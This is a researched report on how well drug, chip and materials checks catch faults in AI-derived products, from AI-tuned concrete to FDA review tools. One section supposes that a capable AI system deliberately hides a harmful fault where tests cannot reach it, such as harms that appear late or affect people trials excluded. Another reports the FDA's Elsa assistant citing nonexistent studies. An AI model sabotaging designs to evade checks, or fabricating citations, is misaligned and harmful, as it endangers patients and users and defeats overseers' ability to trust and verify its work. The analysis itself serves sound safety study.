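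### Concrete in a Minnesota data centre

Concrete has a much better record of use. Meta, the concrete supplier Amrize and the University of Illinois developed a mix for Meta's data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota. Meta's software uses a method called Bayesian optimisation. It predicts the properties of untested recipes, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and proposes the next recipe for the laboratory to test. The result is then used to improve the model.

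The final mix replaced 40% of the usual cement with slag from ironmaking and ash from coal power stations, according to ENR's *Amrize, Meta Partner on Low-Carbon Concrete for Minnesota Data Center*. Builders have used both for decades, so the AI's contribution was to find good proportions. People chose the ingredients and the goals, and Amrize controls the formula its plants use. The team poured a test slab at the site.

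ENR reports that the search took 18 physical trials, about a tenth of the usual number. *Garg’s AI-optimized concrete in datacenter construction collaboration wins Project of the Year* (Garg, 2026) mentions laboratory tests of more than 100 recipes. These may include the tests used to train the model. If so, a company starting without such data would save much less than nine-tenths of the usual testing.

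The mix reached its required strength 43% faster than the original formula and shrank 9.5% less as it dried. Amrize puts the mix's carbon footprint 35% below the regional average. That comparison doesn't isolate the AI's contribution, because an experienced engineer using the same slag and ash would also have beaten the average. A fairer test would give an engineer the same ingredients and number of trials.

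The accounts also differ on how much of the concrete Meta has used. ENR reports that it is in use across the 715,000-square-foot campus. Meta's *AI for American-Produced Cement and Concrete* (2026) reports its use in one support section of one building's floor slab and says the mix is now qualified for other areas. Meta's later and narrower account is more likely to be right, since the company has little reason to understate its success.

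People other than the seller confirm that the concrete is in use, though all of them are connected to the project. Meta, the buyer, also wrote the software, and the university is a partner. An executive at Mortenson, the building contractor, praised the mix to ENR. An outside consultancy verified the environmental declaration, which covers the concrete's carbon footprint but not its strength.

This material was relatively easy to bring into use. Its ingredients were already on the market, so the mix didn't need the chemical registration that a new molecule would. Meta says that AI does not change laboratory validation, field trials, engineering sign-off or compliance with building codes. Contractors routinely crush sample cylinders from the concrete they pour, often after 7 and 28 days, which would expose a weak batch. Slow chemical attack is harder to rule out. The university prepared samples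 to test sulphate resistance at 56 and 90 days, but the slab has to last for decades.

Other AI-tuned concrete is probably in use. Meta released its software openly in 2023, and Quadrel, which sells software to concrete producers, has built it into tools for daily mix design. Neither company has given comparable measurements for those mixes.

### Coolants, carbon capture and magnets

The coolant closest to sale may be one from Orbital Industries, a startup in London and San Francisco. The company used its model Orb, which simulates the behaviour of atoms, to screen hundreds of thousands of candidates for a PFAS-free liquid to cool AI chips. PFAS are very persistent chemicals that regulators are restricting. Kahn (2026) reports in *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials* that the company has made a family of molecules, found a contract manufacturer and begun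 qualification with major chip providers. It plans to start selling the coolant in 2027.

Jonathan Godwin, Orbital's chief executive, told Kahn that developing a coolant normally takes "10 years and $100 million", and that Orbital had done it in months for far less. The comparison is premature because the ten years would include qualification, which Orbital's coolant has yet to finish. All the details come from the company. Nvidia's venture arm has invested in Orbital, which suggests interest from a chipmaker but is not evidence from testing. Orbital has not disclosed its revenue or number of customers, according to The Next Web's *Orbital Industries raises $50M Series B for AI-designed data-centre hardware*.

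PFAS coolants show why a customer's approval isn't enough. They worked well in electronics for years, but 3M, a leading maker, has left the business because PFAS hardly break down in the environment. A chip company testing seals and solder has no reason to measure how long a coolant persists in the environment.

Orbital first focused on carbon capture and aviation fuel. Amazon's *Orbital Materials and AWS Enter Strategic Partnership* (2024) announced that Amazon's cloud division and the startup would evaluate AI-designed materials for removing carbon dioxide at data centres. Neither company seems to have published results, so there is no evidence yet that the carbon-capture material works outside a laboratory.

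Materials Nexus, another startup, says AI helped it develop MagNex, a magnet without rare-earth metals, in three months. Richter's *Materials Nexus AI-based material development produces new magnets* repeats the claim that MagNex costs 80% less to produce than a rare-earth magnet. That figure is a forecast until a factory makes the magnet in quantity, and there seems to be no later news of factory production.

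Niron Magnetics' magnet, which the company doesn't present as AI-designed, gives an idea of how long that can take. Niron became a separate company in 2013. Its commercial pilot plant can make a little over five tonnes a year, and it planned to open a 1,500-tonne plant in 2026, according to Mining Technology's *Niron Magnetics magnet production facility*. SMM's *Niron Launches Rare-Earth-Free Magnet Plant in Minnesota, US* now gives the opening date as early 2027. Tom Grainger, a Niron executive, told the defence publication Janes that there were many interesting ideas in magnetic materials and "very few of them make it through". Even if AI cut the design of such a magnet to three months, the company would still face most of the 14 years from 2013 to 2027.

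### The study that MIT disowned

Individual projects can't show whether AI makes a materials company more productive overall, but a paper published in November 2024 appeared to. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed to have data on more than 1,000 researchers at a large US company that had introduced an AI tool for generating materials. Teams with the tool supposedly produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations, as The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data* recounts. The last figure mattered most because it implied that the extra materials had made it from the laboratory into products.

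The paper spread quickly. Major newspapers covered it, and the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service cited it, according to Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel prizewinner, had promoted the work.

In *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a computational materials physicist describes how the productivity paper was discredited. Someone with expertise in the field noticed serious problems and told Acemoglu, who took them to MIT. The physicist also lists warning signs that others had collected. The experiment supposedly began in 2020, before Toner-Rodgers started the PhD, and it was unclear why a huge company would give one student years of private data. The same AI tool supposedly designed ceramics, glasses and polymers, although these materials differ widely. Nearly every measure of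 success gave a clean, statistically significant result.

After a confidential review, MIT announced on 16 May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research". In the same statement, *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), Acemoglu and fellow economist David Autor said nobody should rely on the findings. Toner-Rodgers had left the university. MIT asked the public archive that hosted the paper to withdraw it. According to an editor's note from The Atlantic, the archive removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements.

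MIT cited student privacy law and did not publish its review's findings, so outsiders don't know whether the company experiment took place but had unreliable data, or never happened. In either case, neither the figures nor their withdrawal is evidence about whether AI raises productivity.

Most of the remaining accounts come from the people who built the tools, and they report how long the search took, which was 80 hours for the electrolyte and 18 trials for the concrete. Neither project had a comparison group working without AI. A company could find out whether AI helps bring materials into use by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen teams and following every team's materials until customers bought them or the company gave up. For a material that takes as long to develop as Niron's magnet, this would take more than a decade.

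## Faults that pass the same checks

Few AI-derived products have been in use long enough to show how often faults get past every check. Thousands of drugs and chips designed by people went through the same trials, reviews and sign-off, so their record gives a rough idea of what to expect. There seems to be no comparable count of faults in materials.

### New risks in approved drugs

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted three kinds of event up to February 2017: withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), and a safety communication, in which the FDA alerts doctors and patients to a risk. Overall, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

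Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications, so in most cases the drug stayed on sale and doctors learned to use it more carefully. According to Pharmacy Times' *Drug safety concerns often noted after receiving FDA approval*, Nicholas Downing said the number of new risks showed that the FDA took monitoring seriously, but that many patients took the drugs before the risks became clear.

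The 32% is not a miss rate, because some of the harms were probably too rare for any normal trial to detect. The figure also omits smaller label changes and harms that nobody has yet linked to a drug.

A wider definition gives a much higher figure. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, and reports later safety actions for 36 of them (69%). Of these, 33 had new entries in the ordinary "warnings and precautions" section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six had new boxed warnings, four had safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons. Downing and colleagues' narrower definition would therefore include at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%).

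Downing and colleagues also looked for features at the time of approval that went with more or fewer events, adjusting each for the others.

| Feature | Rate of safety events relative to other drugs |
|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric disease | 3.78 |
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 |
| Biological drug, such as an antibody | 1.93 |
| Approved close to the FDA's deadline | 1.90 |
| Reviewed in under 200 days | 0.46 |

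On these figures, a small molecule like zasocitinib should have fewer events than an antibody like GB-0895, if the FDA approves both. The overall 32% could be too high for AI-derived drugs that act on familiar targets, because doctors already know many of the side effects, and too low for a drug like rentosertib, because nobody knows what blocking TNIK for ten years does to a person.

### How many patients a rare harm needs

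Suppose a drug harms a share *p* of the people who take it. The chance that it harms none of *n* patients in a trial is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the trial can't reasonably rule out:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. They advised using it only for more than 30 patients. The rule gives a bound of 1% for 300 patients, where the exact bound is 0.99%, but 30% for ten patients, where the exact bound is 26%.

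| Patients who took the drug, none harmed | 95% upper bound on the harm | People harmed per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a drug seriously injures one person in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has an 18% chance of including at least one case. If 500,000 people then take the drug, it will injure about 100 of them. Zasocitinib's late-stage trials had nearly 3,000 patients, which is large for a psoriasis pill, but some of them took a placebo or another drug, so a harm that never appeared in the trials could still affect somewhat more than one in 1,000 people who take it.

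The rule assumes that doctors would have noticed every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. A six-month trial can't show an injury that takes two years to develop, however many patients it includes.

Harms that also happen without the drug are even harder to detect. If 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway and the drug raises this to 1.5%, doctors will see heart attacks in both treated and untreated patients and have no obvious reason to blame the drug. A trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

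In November 2026 the FDA warned of a rare eye condition in people taking GLP-1 drugs, a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs sold since 2005, RAPS's *This Week* reports. When a side effect first turns up after approval, companies have to tell doctors how common it is. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance has them use 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trial patients, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. This can greatly overstate the risk. A harm that affects one person in 100,000 but never appeared among 3,000 trial patients could be listed on the label as affecting up to one in 1,000.

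### Chips that need another version

For chips, the usual measure is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version is good enough to go into production. The others need at least one redesign, called a respin. The Wilson Research Group has surveyed engineers about this for many years with Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that the share fell from around 30% to 24%, and then to 14% in the 2024 survey. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) gives the latest figure as 5%.

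Some of the earlier fall may be due to a change in who answered the survey. Until 2022 participants came from industry mailing lists, and since 2024 a company has supplied screened participants. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) therefore advises caution in comparing figures from before and after this change. The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, although many participants skipped some of the questions in 2024.

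The company's overview, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), lists 320 participants who worked on custom chips. An especially large share came from processor and AI-accelerator projects. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people. That is too few for a precise estimate, but chance alone wouldn't normally produce a fall from 14.4%. Harry Foster, who runs the study at Siemens EDA, says the data don't show what caused the fall.

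A respin means that simulation and sign-off missed something, or that the company changed what it wanted. It also means that somebody caught the problem before customers got the chip. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins were design errors due to changes in the specification, and that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that plans for respins may send the first version to the factory earlier than it otherwise would, so the number of respins can make the checks look worse than they are. A chip that goes straight into production can still contain faults that turn up years later.

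The 5% figure doesn't apply to a single AI-designed block, because one bad block is enough to make a whole chip fail. If a chip has 100 blocks, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, all of them will be right only 4.8% of the time. AlphaChip's floorplans also don't change the chip's logic, so they can't cause the logic errors behind many respins. The survey is a better guide to what might happen with whole processors written by agents, most of which nobody has manufactured.

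### The Pentium division bug

Intel began selling the Pentium processor in 1993. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, found that his Pentium gave the wrong answer for 1/824633702441. Intel eventually offered to replace every faulty chip, which cost it $475 million.

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the Pentium's division fault by examining the chip under a microscope. The chip used a version of long division, looking up each digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries using the first few bits of the remainder and the divisor. The designers put zeros in the entries they thought the circuit would never use, but they drew the boundary of this region slightly wrong, so 16 entries that should have held a 2 held a 0. The circuit could reach five of them. The method can recover from a digit that is slightly off, but not from a 0 in place of a 2.

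Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy some of the entries. The pattern of missing entries fits a mathematical mistake better.

The circuit reached a bad entry in only about one in nine billion random divisions. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, estimates that the chip itself would take 75 minutes of continuous division to reach one. A simulation running 100,000 times slower would need about 14 years. Pratt also explains that the engineers' own tests were unlikely to help, because nobody writes a test for a table entry they believe the circuit can't reach. Random tests have a better chance, since they don't depend on what the engineers believe.

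Pratt also criticizes hand-checked proofs because they give engineers confidence without much certainty. Chipmakers now routinely use software to prove arithmetic circuits correct, so they would probably catch this fault before manufacture.

Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, said it could happen every few days. The rate depends on which numbers people divide. Pratt took whole numbers below 100 and subtracted a millionth from each, giving numbers like 4.999999. When he divided these by one another, about one result in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. Rounding can easily produce such numbers in real programs, so the error rate on random inputs may be a poor guide to the rate in actual use. Even so, Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in ordinary work.

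Intel's testers had found the fault by May 1994. The company corrected the design for later chips but did not tell customers, so people went on using faulty chips even though one of Intel's checks had caught the fault. Intel fixed the table by putting a 2 in every unused entry, not only the five that caused errors. The circuit no longer depended on anyone correctly identifying which entries it could reach, and the table's circuitry became about a third smaller.

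One famous bug is not enough to judge how common such bugs are. By 1995 Intel had listed 21 known faults in the Pentium, only one of which is widely remembered.

### What the specification leaves out

Some products fail even though every part does what its specification requires. Suppose two blocks on a chip may each draw up to 4 watts, but the supply can deliver only 7. Both blocks pass their own tests, and the chip works until a program runs both at full power at once. *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that such interactions cause a growing share of chip failures. Different teams may be responsible for the parts, and sometimes nobody writes down the requirement the parts must meet together until engineers first switch on the finished chip.

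Drug trials have a similar gap. They often exclude people who have severe kidney disease or take certain other medicines, but doctors may later prescribe the drug to these people. Checks on materials have also missed problems, such as the persistence of PFAS coolants in the environment.

AI systems could make such omissions more serious. An experienced engineer often meets unwritten requirements because most working designs meet them, but an AI agent may not, as the much slower versions of VerCore showed.

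### Faults meant to pass a check

As far as anyone knows, all of these faults were honest mistakes, and most checks depend on that more than they appear to. Suppose a set of tests covers 99% of the situations in which a product will be used. The tests will catch about 99% of faults whose position is unrelated to what they cover. But a designer who knew the tests and wanted a fault to survive would put it in the other 1%, where the tests would always miss it. A second check would help less against this designer than against honest mistakes, because the designer could look for a gap that both checks share.

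Critics of design-only AI can therefore argue that a good record of catching honest mistakes gives little assurance if a capable system ever deliberately designs something harmful. Chip companies already worry about people doing this with hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a design. A milder form of the problem can arise without bad intent, because when developers repeatedly discard designs that fail a test, the remaining faults tend to be ones the test can't detect.

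A physical test gives the same result whether the model introduced a fault by mistake or on purpose. A molecule that poisons the liver will poison a rat's liver either way, and a crystal scatters X-rays according to where its atoms are. Once chemists have made a molecule, the model has no further control over it, and the molecule can't behave differently just because it is in a trial.

This is a good reply for faults that the tests cover. The 3/*n* rule doesn't depend on intent either. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain injury, the injury's true rate is probably below one in 1,000, even if somebody designed the drug to cause it. But the rule applies only to people like those in the trial, and only for as long as the trial lasted. A hostile designer would therefore look for harms that appear later or mainly affect people the trial excluded.

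The reply is weaker for chips than for drugs. A chip's behaviour depends on its inputs, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. A mathematical proof that covers every input is much stronger protection, provided the specification is correct and someone other than the designer wrote it.

The FDA asks for data on individual patients and inspects clinics because a company might misreport its results. These checks were designed to catch people who lie about a product, not faults deliberately hidden in the product's own design. No known case involving an AI-derived drug, chip or material shows how well they would work against such faults.

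### Shorter drug reviews

In June 2025 the FDA announced priority vouchers for products that served certain national goals, such as affordability or manufacturing in the United States. The vouchers were meant to cut the agency's review from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two. McGovern reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026) that the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than normal. The drugs had to meet the same legal standard for approval as other drugs. None of the drugs McGovern names is usually described as AI-derived.

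The first approval was an easy case because it went to Augmentin XR, an antibiotic that the FDA had originally approved in 2002 and that a company now wanted to make in a US factory, according to Drug Discovery News' *Weekly Rundown*. Other vouchers went to new drugs, including a gene therapy for deafness. RAPS's *DIA* quotes Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, calling the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers".

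Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme. The health department said the programme was continuing, but the FDA had awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May.

It is much too early to know whether the faster reviews missed anything. Among the drugs in Downing and colleagues' study that had a safety event, three-quarters had their first one at least two and a half years after approval. At the study's rates, only about one of the 12 voucher drugs would have an event in its first two and a half years. Even if the short reviews doubled the risk, the expected number would be two instead of one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

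In the older data, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as others, probably because reviewers finish sooner when the evidence is clear. The data therefore don't show that quick reviews are dangerous, but the result may not apply to reviews that are short because of a voucher. Drugs approved close to the deadline had nearly twice the rate of events. Reviewers may have rushed these approvals, or the applications may have been difficult and taken all the available time.

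The evidence against accelerated approval is stronger, but that programme shortens the trials instead of the review. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early measurement, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that fast routes of this kind often rest on fewer and shorter trials, and cites studies that link faster approval to more safety problems later. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports a similar pattern for rare-disease drugs. By the 3/*n* rule, we should expect some increase when fewer people have taken a drug before it goes on sale. The risk may be worth taking for patients who would otherwise die soon.

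Staffing may matter as much as any of these programmes. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). If AI leads to many more applications, the agency will have fewer people to review them.

### Automated checks

In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant based on a language model. The agency said Elsa would summarise reports of side effects, speed up the review of trial plans and help choose which factories to inspect. The next month, some employees told CNN that it had cited studies that did not exist. The FDA doesn't seem to have published any measurement of whether reviewers who use Elsa find more or fewer faults.

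The evidence is better for AIM-NASH, the tool that scores liver biopsies. Drug Discovery News reports that it matched or beat expert assessment, with less variation between readings. It does one narrow job, so its developers could compare its scores with pathologists' scores for the same slides. Summarising an application is harder to test because the most serious error is leaving out something that the reviewer then never looks for.

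Chip companies have a strong reason to automate their checks, because verification takes about half of a project's time and most projects run late. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) lists the main uses of AI as finding the causes of faults, writing tests and analysing coverage. More and better tests could well help, but first-silicon success has kept falling as these tools have spread, and nobody knows whether it would have fallen further without them. Relying on such tools alone can mislead, as when the A-Lab's automated X-ray analysis helped the laboratory count known compounds as new ones.

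In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi propose that companies test any model used to support an approval against what happened to real patients, not against other models. Companies would also have to show reviewers the model's assumptions and the ways it fails.

The same idea would work for the FDA's own tools. The agency could give Elsa the original applications for the 71 drugs in Downing and colleagues' study that later had safety events, mixed with applications for drugs that did not, and see whether it finds warning signs that the reviewers missed. The main difficulty is that the later warnings are probably in the model's training data. The FDA would have to use recent drugs whose problems came to light after the model was trained, and wait a few years to have enough of them.
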